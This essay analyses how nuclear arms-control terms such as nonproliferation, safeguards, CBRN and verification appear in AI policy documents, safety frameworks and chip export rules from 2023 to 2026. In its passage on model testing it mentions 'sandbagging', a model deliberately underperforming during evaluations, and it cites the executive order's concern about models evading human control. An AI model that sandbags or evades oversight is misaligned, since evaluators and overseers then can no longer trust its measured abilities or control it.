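# Nuclear-derived vocabulary in AI policy documents since 2023

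## The nuclear rules behind the words, and the AI documents that use them

Since 2023, governments and AI companies have produced many policy documents on artificial intelligence, including summit declarations, executive orders, laws, and companies' own safety frameworks. These documents share some vocabulary with nuclear arms control, and seven terms stand out. *Nonproliferation* means preventing a dangerous technology from reaching more states or groups. In the nuclear field, *safeguards* are the accounting and inspections an international agency uses to check that civilian nuclear material does not end up in weapons. In AI, the word usually means protections a company puts on its own model. *CBRN* stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. A *red line* is a limit, declared in advance, that nobody must cross. A *tripwire* is a condition, set in advance, that triggers a stated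 response. *Verification* means that one party, or an outside body, checks that another party keeps its commitments. A *secure enclave* is a sealed part of a processor, or by extension a guarded facility, that protects data and code from outsiders.

Not all of these terms come from the nuclear field; "secure enclave", for instance, comes from computing. But several have a precise meaning in nuclear governance, backed by treaties and inspectors, and readers who see them in an AI document may assume they have similar backing there. Whether they do depends on the term and the document, so it helps to know the outlines of both the nuclear rules and the AI texts.

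### The treaty, the agency and the suppliers

The central treaty of the nuclear system is the 1968 *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, which the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs publishes. It defines a "nuclear-weapon state" as one that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five countries qualify: the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), the United Kingdom, France and China. Every other country can join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state, whatever it has built since. This includes India, which tested a device in 1974.

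The bargain between the two classes is openly unequal. Under Article I, the five promise not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help other states make them. Under Articles II and III, the others promise not to make or receive such weapons, and they accept international inspection to show that they are keeping the promise. The five have no duty to accept inspection. In return, the others get an "inalienable right" to civilian nuclear energy, with access to equipment and know-how (Article IV), and an undertaking by all parties to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, with no deadline (Article VI). Carl Robichaud, who co-leads the nuclear weapons programme at the grantmaker Longview Philanthropy, writes in Asterisk that the United States and the Soviet Union still had 57,000 nuclear weapons aimed at each other when the Cold War ended. A state can leave the treaty on three months' notice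 if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk.

Inspection is the job of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which is older than the treaty. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI*, trace it to 1957 and to President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech. Its founders wanted it to promote civilian nuclear power as well as to police it. The agency has no general right to walk into a country. Each non-nuclear-weapon state negotiates its own agreement with it, and then, as Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, describes, declares how much nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors visit the declared sites, take measurements and compare them with the state's accounts. (The United States and the Soviet Union developed a separate practice of checking each other's arsenals,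 outside the IAEA.)

The system was weak at detecting anything a state left off its declaration. In the 1990s the IAEA discovered that Romania and North Korea had secretly extracted plutonium and that Iraq had run a covert weapons programme. It responded with the Additional Protocol, a stricter agreement that gives inspectors more information and quicker access. Signing is voluntary, and 140 states have signed, according to Robichaud's Asterisk essay.

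The rules also bind sellers. Under Article III, no party may supply nuclear material, or equipment specially made for processing it, to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless the material comes under IAEA safeguards. The article doesn't list the equipment it covers, so in 1974 exporting countries agreed on a "trigger list" of items whose sale requires safeguards. After India's nuclear test that year, some of them formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The group's guidelines are voluntary, but its members write them into their own export laws, which apply to private firms. A company that makes parts for uranium centrifuges, for example, needs a licence from its own government to sell them abroad.

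The treaty and the lists are only part of the reason so few countries have nuclear weapons. Robichaud thinks that only nine countries have the bomb mainly because most of the others weighed the benefits and drawbacks and decided against it. In Robichaud's account, the treaty in its early years was closer to "a white picket fence" than a barrier. The United States and the Soviet Union also protected allies who went without nuclear weapons. The UN authorised sanctions against Iraq, Iran and North Korea, and Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and in Syria in 2007. An AI policy written in nuclear vocabulary has no such protection, sanctions or military force behind it.

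### Models, weights and compute

Developers train an AI model by using enormous amounts of computation to adjust the numbers inside it until its outputs are good. The finished numbers are the *model weights*, and anyone who has a copy of them can run the model. Stealing plutonium reduces the store it came from, but a thief can steal weights by copying them, which leaves the original file in place.

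*Compute* means computing work, or the chips that do it. The usual unit for training compute is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation. Executive Order 14110, President Biden's October 2023 order on AI (full text on GovInfo, the US government's document service), had reporting rules for any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if trained mainly on biological sequence data. It also had reporting rules for any computing cluster with a theoretical maximum above 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster running at 10²⁰ operations per second would take a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to do 10²⁶ operations. Real clusters run well below their theoretical maximum, so they would take longer.

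A *frontier developer* is a company that trains the most capable AI models. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) defines the frontier as general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day, along with some narrower systems that could cause harm. A model can therefore fall behind the frontier without changing, simply because a better one is released, which makes frontier models harder to define than plutonium. A compute threshold is one way to fix the line, but developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute, so a fixed number gradually stops identifying the models its drafters had in mind.

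### Who holds the technology, and can anyone measure it?

Nuclear governance assumes that states hold the dangerous technology, or at least control whoever does. Only states can join the NPT. Safeguards apply to nuclear material in a state's territory, under its jurisdiction, or under its control anywhere. The treaty has no provisions on companies and hardly needs them, since a government can license a reactor, inspect it and take away the fuel. In AI, private companies train most of the leading models and keep the weights. Biden's order reflected this by having the Secretary of Commerce require companies to report who owned and possessed the weights of certain powerful models, and how they protected those weights. The government had to rely on companies for information that a state running its own enrichment plant would already have.

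Nuclear governance also assumes that inspectors can measure the dangerous material. A nuclear weapon requires plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Both are hard to produce, and inspectors can detect tiny traces of them. Afina and Lewis regard this as the decisive difference between nuclear material and AI. AI is general-purpose software, and much of it is openly available, so they conclude that IAEA-style inspection would not work for it.

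Baker is more hopeful, and proposes checking the specialised chips that large training runs need, using mechanisms built into the chips together with inspections of data centres. Baker argues that with enough preparation the obstacles would be no worse than ones that states have already overcome in nuclear arms control. The most important preparations are to develop inspection methods that protect secrets at an acceptable price, and to set up a limited first system that governments could extend quickly once they wanted to.

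To some extent these authors are talking about different things. Afina and Lewis are right about weights, which anyone can copy. But they accept that training, the part Baker wants to inspect, may need supercomputers and heavy investment. Robichaud raises the harder problem for Baker's side in Asterisk, which is that outsiders can find and watch a large computing cluster but struggle to tell whether its owner is using it for good or ill.

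### The AI documents and their legal force

A single word can sit in a press-friendly declaration and in a binding law, and oblige someone to act only in the law.

The best-known international texts come from a series of AI summits, and none of them is a treaty. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023. The Seoul summit followed in May 2024. According to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' declaration, which has an annexed statement of intent on safety science, and twenty-seven countries and the EU signed a longer ministerial statement. Sixteen organisations, nearly all of them companies, also agreed at the summit to the voluntary *Frontier AI Safety Commitments,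 AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and more had joined by February 2025. Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework and to set thresholds beyond which it would consider a model's risks intolerable.

Paris hosted the next summit in February 2025. Krishnamurthy (2025) reports in *AI Action Summit* that India, China, the European Commission and more than fifty other countries signed its statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, while the United States and the United Kingdom did not. New Delhi hosted the fourth summit, the first in the Global South, in February 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). Eighty-seven countries, including all five of the NPT's nuclear-weapon states, endorsed the resulting *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), published by the Indian embassy in Belgrade. The initiatives it covers are voluntary.

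The G7 group of rich democracies ran a parallel effort, the Hiroshima process. Its main document for companies is the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, available from Japan's foreign ministry. The European Commission (2023) published the code, which is also voluntary, on 30 October 2023.

Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which appeared in the Federal Register, on that same day. Executive orders instruct federal agencies, but this one also reached companies by drawing on the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, according to a note to the US Code in the legal database Counsel Stack. In a further order, printed in the Federal Register (2025), he told officials to review the policies and rules that agencies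 had made under Biden's order.

Two laws carry more weight than any of these. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, is binding throughout the Union and has a chapter on general-purpose models. A code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out how their developers can comply. Signing the code is voluntary, but the Act's duties apply either way. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it.

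Companies published such frameworks before any law required them. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December. A framework typically describes which dangerous abilities the company tests for and what it will do when a model shows them. The company writes the framework and can change it. Under SB 53, developers largely choose their own standards, but a large developer that breaks its own published framework may now be breaking state law.

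### Which words appear where

The table covers six sets of texts and excludes the Paris statement, the European and Californian texts, and the company frameworks. "Yes" means only that the word occurs somewhere in the full text, in any sense.

| Document | Nonprolif-eration | Safeguards | CBRN | Red lines | Tripwires | Verification | Secure enclaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima code of conduct, October 2023 | No | Yes | Spelled out | No | No | No | No |
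| Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | No | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Seoul government texts, May 2024 | No | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, May 2024 | No | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | No | No | No | No | No | No | No |

These texts use less nuclear vocabulary than its reputation suggests. None of them contains "red lines" or "tripwires". The three documents of autumn 2023 came out within four days of one another and deal with many of the same dangers, yet one has five of the words, one has two and one has none, so the subject alone can't explain the difference. It probably depends more on who drafted each document and for whom. Biden's order gave work to the Department of Energy, which maintains the American nuclear stockpile,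 and to the Department of Homeland Security, and officials in both use terms like CBRN every day. The Bletchley text had to suit twenty-eight governments, and it expresses concern about "cybersecurity and biotechnology" instead.

Even the order's five words are less nuclear in context than they look in a table. In the GovInfo text, "nonproliferation" appears in an instruction to the Department of Energy to build tools that test whether a model's outputs could pose nuclear, nonproliferation, biological or other threats. The word keeps its old nuclear meaning there, and concerns the spread of weapons rather than limits on who may own an AI model. "Secure enclaves" appears in a list of technologies for protecting personal data. "Verification" refers to technical standards for AI systems and to checks on who holds a cloud computing account, never to one state checking another.

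In the New Delhi Declaration, by contrast, the spread of AI is a goal. Its signatories want wide access to AI resources and take note of a "Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI," where "diffusion" is close to a synonym for "proliferation."

### Word, concept or institution

A three-level test can show how much of the nuclear system came with the borrowed words, which counting them can't. At the first level, the drafters took only the word. At the second, they also took the concept, meaning the duty or mechanism that the word stood for. At the third, they also took the institution, meaning a body with the authority to carry it out.

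Biden's order took at most the word "safeguards" from the nuclear rules. Its definition of a dangerous model includes models released with "technical safeguards" that try to stop users from misusing them. These are the developer's own protections, and they involve no declaration to an outside body and no inspector.

Under Baker's proposal, states would declare where their advanced chips are and inspectors would check, much as they do with uranium. The proposal borrows this concept but makes sense without the IAEA or a copy of it.

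The clearest example of using the institution as a model is a May 2023 memo in which OpenAI's founders argued that the world would eventually need "something like an IAEA for superintelligence efforts". The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, has also backed such an agency. Robichaud objects in Asterisk that the IAEA can work because people agree on what a safe reactor is and which nuclear activities lead towards a bomb, and that no such agreement exists yet for AI. Afina and Lewis would instead model product approval on the US Food and Drug Administration and the pooling of evidence on the UN's climate science panel. None of the documents in the table sets up an international inspectorate.

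A document can also use a concept without naming it. The Seoul company commitments, in the copy held by AGORA (2024), a database of AI policy documents, describe a tripwire but never use the word. Signatories promise to decide in advance what their thresholds are and what they will do if a model reaches one. In the extreme case, they promise not to develop or deploy the model at all.

Some of these words are also ordinary English. People safeguard their savings and draw red lines in divorce settlements. The Hiroshima code applies "safeguard" to intellectual property and to threats from a company's own staff as well as to AI models, and these uses probably do not all come from the IAEA. A reference to the nuclear rules themselves would be better evidence of borrowing, as would a word that still carries the duty it had there. Only the Seoul ministers come close to making such a reference. Their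 statement affirms the importance of acting consistently with UN Security Council Resolution 1540, the 2004 resolution that obliges states to keep weapons of mass destruction, including nuclear ones, out of the hands of non-state groups. However, the statement mentions chemical and biological weapons but not nuclear ones, and it does not use the word "nonproliferation".

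## CBRN: from a class of weapons to a test of AI models

Like the Seoul ministers, Anthropic and OpenAI now single out chemical and biological weapons in their main safety frameworks, although the Californian and European rules that apply to them still include all four CBRN categories. In these documents, the term has become the basis for testing whether an AI model would help someone make or use such a weapon. A company can do most of this testing itself for biological weapons, but it needs the government's help for nuclear weapons.

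### From ABC to CBRN

Armies used to speak of "ABC" weapons, for atomic, biological and chemical, and later of "NBC" weapons, with "nuclear" in place of "atomic". CBRN adds radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. A "dirty bomb" does this with ordinary explosives, and an attacker might also do it by sabotaging a nuclear power station.

The extra letter suited a period when governments worried about terrorists as well as armies. In December 2007 EU governments adopted conclusions on CBRN risks and "bio-preparedness", and the European Commission's paper in response has an annex covering military and terrorist attacks together. *Non-State actors' pursuit of CBRN weapons* (2016) applies the term to improvised weapons and identifies six types of group that might use them. The National Academies' *Chemical Terrorism* (2024) calls such attacks "extremely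 rare" in the history of terrorism.

AI policy adopted this later use of the term. Its drafters mostly have in mind an amateur using a chatbot, and much less often a state with a weapons programme.

### The clauses in orders, codes and laws

Biden's 2023 order, as printed in the Federal Register, defines a "dual-use foundation model" as a large general-purpose model that is, or could easily be modified to be, very good at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The first of its three examples is making it much easier for non-experts to design, synthesize, acquire or use CBRN weapons. The other two are enabling powerful cyberattacks and evading human control.

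The order also has a section on CBRN threats, "with a particular focus on biological weapons". The Secretary of Homeland Security had to assess how people might misuse AI for any of the four kinds of threat, and recommend to the President how to oversee the models concerned. Nearly all the more specific requirements were about biology. The Department of Defense had to commission a study of AI and biosecurity. Officials had to write a screening framework for companies that sell synthetic DNA and other nucleic acids, and agencies that fund life-science research had to make their grant-holders buy from suppliers that followed it. These rules on nucleic acids were the closest the section came to controlling a material.

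PromptRiskDB's *Real-world risks (Risks of misuse of dual-use items and technologies)* reproduces a passage with phrasing like the order's, apparently from a framework that a Chinese standards committee issued in 2024. The passage describes AI "greatly reducing the capability requirements for non-experts" to design, synthesize, acquire and use certain weapons. The four verbs are in the same order as in Biden's text, but the list of weapons omits radiological ones and adds missiles.

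The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote guidance under the same order. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) lists twelve risks of generative AI in alphabetical order, starting with "CBRN Information or Capabilities". NIST says it kept to risks with evidence behind them and left out speculative ones, yet its discussion of CBRN opens with the words "In the future". It then cites research in which language models gave little more help with planning a biological attack than a search engine does, and adds that making a weapon still takes expertise, materials and equipment. The guidance is voluntary and does not require anyone to run a test.

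The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the safety chapter of the EU's code for general-purpose AI, requires signatories always to consider four risks: CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. The CBRN clause covers accidents as well as attacks. It also extends beyond amateurs, because a model can fall under it either by "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors" or by making the resulting harm significantly greater.

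*California SB 53* (2025) defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. One way a model might contribute is by "providing expert-level assistance in the creation or release of" a CBRN weapon, though the law sets no threshold for a model's ability to do this. The law excludes lawful activity of the federal government and information that is already public in much the same form from a source other than an AI model.

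A model can meet one of these definitions but not another. Suppose a model helps a trained virologist make a pathogen more dangerous. That doesn't match the CBRN example in Biden's order, which covers help to non-experts. It fits the European clause if the extra harm is significant. Under California's definition, the result depends on how good the help was, how many people might die, and whether the virologist could have found the same information in a journal.

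The federal order of June 2026, as published in the Federal Register, leaves it to the director of the National Security Agency to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model", in consultation with officials including the heads of two cybersecurity offices. The choice of officials suggests that the White House now worries about hacking at least as much as about weapons.

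### How a company runs the test

A company first chooses a threat by deciding who the attacker is, what they already know and which weapon they want. This choice affects the rest of the test, because different attackers need different help. A novice trying to grow a known virus needs help with basic laboratory technique, while a well-funded team of specialists would want help with problems that have no published solution.

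The company then tests the model. The cheapest tests are written questions about biology or laboratory methods, and human experts may also spend days trying to get dangerous help out of the model. The European code requires testers to prompt the model, and equip it with tools, at least as skilfully as the attacker in the scenario could. They should have a version with as few protections as possible, because a model whose protections make it refuse may still know the answer. They also have to guard against "sandbagging", in which a model performs below its real ability during a test. For most risks, the code suggests allowing at least 20 working days for testing. Outside evaluators must also run tests, unless the model is no more dangerous than one already assessed or the company has searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

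A high score doesn't yet show that the model makes an attack more likely. For that the company needs to measure *uplift*, meaning how much the model improves a person's ability to do the harmful task, compared with other available help. The most direct way is to give the same task to two groups, one with the model and one without, and divide the first group's success rate by the second's:

uplift ratio = (success rate with the model) ÷ (success rate with other help)

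A ratio of 1 means the model made no difference. If 2 people in 100 succeed without the model and 6 in 100 succeed with it, the ratio is 3, although 94 in 100 still fail. The result depends heavily on what "other help" includes. A model looks far more dangerous when the people without it have no internet than when they have a search engine, and California's exclusion of public information in effect requires comparison with people who have a search engine.

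Finally, the company compares the results with a threshold it set beforehand, and it has committed to stronger protections if the results cross that threshold. Companies usually state these thresholds in words. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, from December 2023, graded each kind of risk from "low" to "critical". Neither the European code nor SB 53 gives an uplift ratio above which a model is too dangerous, so someone at the company has to judge whether, say, a ratio of 1.5 is "significant".

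### What a laboratory trial found

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind. In the summer of 2025, the researchers brought 153 people, mostly undergraduates with very little laboratory experience, into a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. The participants had five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was one that gene therapies use, and it isn't known to cause disease. Participants got safety training and a short course on using AI, but no laboratory instruction or protocols, and they had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

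The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Five people in the internet group did so (6.6%), compared with four in the AI group (5.2%). The ratio of the AI group's success rate to the internet group's was 0.79, but with only nine successes in total, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore consistent with the models more than doubling a novice's chances or cutting them to about a quarter.

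Most of the smaller measures favour the AI group. It had the higher success rate in four of the five tasks. In growing cells, its rate was 68.8% against 55.3%, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance, and it finished about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also split the work into 22 steps, and the AI group had the higher completion rate in 21 of them. They then pooled the results in an analysis they had not planned in advance, and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

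The models were weakest at assembling DNA, where they often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants in both groups rated YouTube their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, participants with AI came to think it was helping them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

It's hard to say whether this result would cross a threshold. For the three central tasks, the pooled analysis gives a ratio of 1.32, which would raise a 6.6% success rate to just under 9%. That increase hardly matters for one amateur, but it might if thousands of people were trying. The trial is also too old to be a good guide to current models, and because it recruited only novices, a company can't use it to judge how much a model would help experts.

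### Anthropic's judgements in 2026

Anthropic has more recent results on much stronger models, but they are its own judgements rather than a published trial. Its lower threshold in this area concerns help with known types of chemical or biological weapon, and its higher one concerns novel weapons. In "System Card: Claude Opus 5.5" (September 2026), Anthropic treated that model as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in "Fable and Mythos 5.2" (November 2026), but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

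Anthropic's decision is consistent with the trial's weak result because Opus 5.5 is more than a year newer than the models in the trial. A company may also treat a model as dangerous without proof of uplift if it can't show that the model is safe.

The higher threshold is harder to test. Anthropic reworded it in version 3.3 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (May 2026) to "better track the threat model of concern". According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the old wording was about helping moderately resourced teams with expert backing. The new wording is about whether a model could stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon, and Anthropic describes the change as a clarification. A trial with undergraduates can't show whether a model meets that threshold, and nobody can responsibly run the full experiment because it would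 mean developing the weapon, so testers have to rely on partial tasks and experts' opinions of the output.

### Which letters the companies kept

Companies tended to adopt CBRN as a whole when they first wrote these frameworks. OpenAI's 2023 beta framework tracked it as a single category, alongside cybersecurity, persuasion and model autonomy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) likewise applied stricter standards to models that could help with CBRN weapons.

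OpenAI then split the category. The second version of its *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025, tracks "Biological and Chemical" capabilities. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* puts "Nuclear and Radiological" on a separate list of research categories, which might pose severe risks but "do not yet meet our criteria". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. A nuclear explosion is severe and irreversible, so OpenAI presumably doubted whether AI help with one was plausible, measurable or novel.

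Anthropic also narrowed its category. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, describes the weapons thresholds in the February 2026 version of the policy as chemical and biological. By July, the policy had reached version 3.4.

OpenAI returned to the full acronym in May 2026, when it published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet its obligations under Californian and European rules. The framework covers cybersecurity, CBRN, harmful manipulation and loss of control, the four risks in the European code. OpenAI therefore has one framework that treats nuclear risk as a research topic and another that includes it in a category the company manages for regulators.

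Google DeepMind and Meta also differ from each other. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), a comparison by a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, lists the versions current in November 2025. Google DeepMind's version has a CBRN category, while Meta's covers only chemical and biological weapons.

| Company | Document | Weapons category |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework (Beta), December 2023 | CBRN |
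| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework version 2, April 2025 | Biological and chemical; nuclear and radiological on a research list |
| OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | CBRN |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy version 2.0, October 2024 | CBRN |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy version 3.0, February 2026 | Chemical and biological |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework version 3.0, September 2025 | CBRN |
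| Meta | Frontier AI Framework version 1.1, July 2025 | Chemical and biological |

The table shows headings, and a company can test for a risk that has no heading of its own. But a heading comes with a threshold, and without a threshold the company has not committed to any specific response if the test goes badly.

### Why nuclear tests need the government

To judge whether a model gives correct instructions for a weapon, a tester has to know what correct instructions look like. In biology, much of that knowledge is in journals and among university scientists whom a company can hire. But US law classifies information about the design and manufacture of nuclear weapons as *Restricted Data*, which only people with the right security clearance may see, so an ordinary employee of an AI company can't write or mark a good test on bomb design.

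The people who can do so work for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Department of Energy's weapons agency, and for its laboratories. In his order, Biden told Homeland Security to bring Department of Energy experts together with private AI laboratories to assess what models could do. Anthropic has worked directly with the NNSA, including in 2025 on a filter for suspicious nuclear conversations.

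Case Lackner and Kara (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance*, think that the need for secret knowledge may be one reason why AI developers have discussed nuclear weapons less than biological ones. They also think that developers can do much without it. A terrorist group might be able to build a crude device using public information, so the main obstacle is obtaining plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which states keep behind fences and armed guards. On this view, developers should test whether a model would help someone steal the material or sabotage a power station, rather than whether it would help them design a bomb.

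Their report draws on meetings in 2025 between nuclear security experts and AI developers, with funding from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The participants generally expected AI to help attackers most in choosing a target and planning the attack. Licensing applications, environmental studies and court records make a great deal of information about civilian nuclear sites public. Few people could work through all of it, but a model might be able to, and might also infer what had been redacted. Some experts pointed out that software could sift large amounts of data before the latest models, so it is unclear how much of this would be new.

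This helps explain why OpenAI put nuclear risk on its research list. If the main obstacle is getting uranium from a guarded store, even perfect instructions may change little. Instructions could matter more for a virus that someone can grow, or a chemical that a student can make from commercial ingredients. But this argument covers only weapons design. It doesn't justify leaving out help with planning a raid on a nuclear site, which none of the biological tests would detect.

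### Military uses that the category leaves out

In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) object to the emphasis on CBRN altogether. They argue that it has drawn attention away from armed forces' existing use of AI to gather intelligence, watch people and select targets. They cite the AI systems Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy, which they say contributed to a large number of civilian deaths in Gaza. These are not general-purpose models like Claude or ChatGPT, but Khlaaf and colleagues see them as a precedent because defence contractors are now adapting general-purpose models for similar work.

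Khlaaf and colleagues also object to the remedies. They argue that fear of CBRN weapons led policymakers to rely on compute thresholds and on limits to the release of model weights. Neither measure addresses the personal data in a model's training set, which an army or an adversary could use to find and track people. Khlaaf and colleagues would remove such data from training sets, and perhaps keep military AI entirely separate from commercial models. They also complained that almost no existing model passed the compute threshold in Biden's order. That complaint is weaker now, since SB 53 uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations and OpenAI publishes a framework to comply with the law.

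SB 53 supports their main point, though. It excludes lawful federal activity from "catastrophic risk", so a model that helps the US armed forces choose targets lawfully does not pose such a risk by doing so, regardless of how many people die.

The usual reply is that CBRN deserves priority because of its worst case: a successful biological attack might kill far more people than any targeting system, and nobody could undo it. OpenAI's criteria, which emphasize severe and irreversible harm, follow this reasoning. Defenders can also say that the risk is less hypothetical than it was in 2024. A press release from the California State Senate quotes an expert group's finding that evidence of models contributing to CBRN risks for novices "has grown".

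Severity is a good reason to have the CBRN category, but a weaker reason for having so little on military use, since a law can cover both. If anything, the nuclear precedent supports Khlaaf and colleagues, because arms control mostly limited what states did with their own weapons. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026), who work at an American national laboratory, take nuclear policy as their model and conclude that military AI is the pressing problem. They also treat nuclear policy as a stand-in for policy on chemical, biological and radiological weapons. Drafters who borrowed CBRN for AI instead kept the list of weapons but shifted their attention from military use to use by amateurs.

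### Word, concept and institution

AI documents plainly borrowed the term CBRN, which was a label for planners who had to prepare for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards at once. The term was never purely nuclear, and no single treaty has ever covered all four kinds of weapon. The Chemical Weapons Convention has its own inspectors, separate from the IAEA's, and the Biological Weapons Convention has none.

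AI policy adopted the planners' concept, a short list of the worst things an attacker might use, largely unchanged. The concept of uplift did not come from the nuclear rules. An AI tester has to estimate how much more dangerous a model would make a particular attacker, and these attackers are mostly hypothetical. An IAEA inspector checking a state's uranium doesn't need to make that kind of estimate.

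AI policy adopted the term "CBRN" without an accompanying treaty body. Companies mostly judge their own models for chemical and biological risk, with some outside evaluation under the European code, but for nuclear risk they need the NNSA, a national weapons agency with no mandate to inspect AI developers.

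## Nonproliferation: controlling who can obtain chips and models

Nonproliferation policy tries to control who can obtain a model or the means to build one, whereas a CBRN test measures what a model can do for an attacker. The term is the most plainly nuclear of the seven, since it appears in the title of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT).

Nonproliferation is a strategy of restricting a scarce input. The states that can produce plutonium or highly enriched uranium agree to deny them to outsiders, or to supply them only on conditions. In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Horowitz and Kahn call this "an export cartel" and point out that such a cartel works only while its members control something others can't get without them. The strategy also involves a lasting division between holders and non-holders. Most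 governments have tolerated that division under the NPT because the alternative is more countries with nuclear weapons.

Advanced chips are the nearest thing AI has to enriched uranium. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) reported that the Taiwanese company TSMC made 90% of advanced AI chips, and that the Dutch company ASML was the only maker of the machines needed to print them. American companies design the leading chips, and the US government can regulate even those made in Taiwan because its export law covers foreign goods produced with American technology.

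### Two proposals that use the word

O'Keefe, who previously worked at OpenAI, adapted the title "Chips for Peace" from Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech. Under the proposal, member states would commit to regulating frontier AI at home, sharing the benefits of safe systems (especially with countries that would otherwise miss out), and keeping non-members from developing or acquiring high-risk models. O'Keefe calls the third commitment nonproliferation. Its main tools are export controls on chips and security rules to prevent the theft of model weights. A member that broke the rules would risk being expelled and losing access to chips and cloud computing.

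This plan keeps more of the NPT's bargain than most, since states get something in return for accepting limits. O'Keefe also warns that a state might take the shared chips or weights and then leave. The NPT has the same weakness. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

By contrast, *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) reserves nonproliferation for terrorists and other rogue actors, who might otherwise obtain "capable AI hackers and virologists". Governments would treat advanced chips like enriched uranium, licensing sales and tracking each chip. Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Schmidt a former chief executive of Google, and Wang the founder of the data company Scale AI. The paper also warns that great powers might fight over superintelligence, which it defines as AI that is vastly better than humans at nearly all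 cognitive tasks. Between superpowers it relies on deterrence, in which each holds back because the others could sabotage its AI projects. The United States and China would thus both be among the holders, as they are under the NPT.

Chip controls help keep dangerous models from terrorists only indirectly. Training a frontier model takes a huge number of chips, which no terrorist group is likely to own, but running a finished model takes far fewer. A terrorist's easiest route to a dangerous model is therefore to use or steal someone else's. Chip controls reduce the number of companies and states that can train such models, but keeping those models from terrorists then depends on how well their developers guard the weights.

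### The Diffusion Framework of January 2025

The US government came closest to making this strategy law in the last week of Biden's presidency. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control office, took effect on 13 January 2025 and gave companies until 15 May to comply. It required a licence to send advanced chips anywhere, with looser or stricter terms depending on the destination. The regulatory text, listed in AGORA as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), sorts countries roughly as follows.

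| Group | Members | Advanced chips | Weights of the most advanced closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favoured | The United States and 18 others, including the UK, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan | Few restrictions on companies headquartered in the group | Available to companies headquartered in the group, under security conditions |
| Middle | Most other countries, including India, Israel, Poland and Switzerland | Licences normally granted up to a national cap, and refused above it | Licences normally refused to companies headquartered there |
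| Arms-embargoed | China, Russia and others | Licences normally refused | Licences normally refused |

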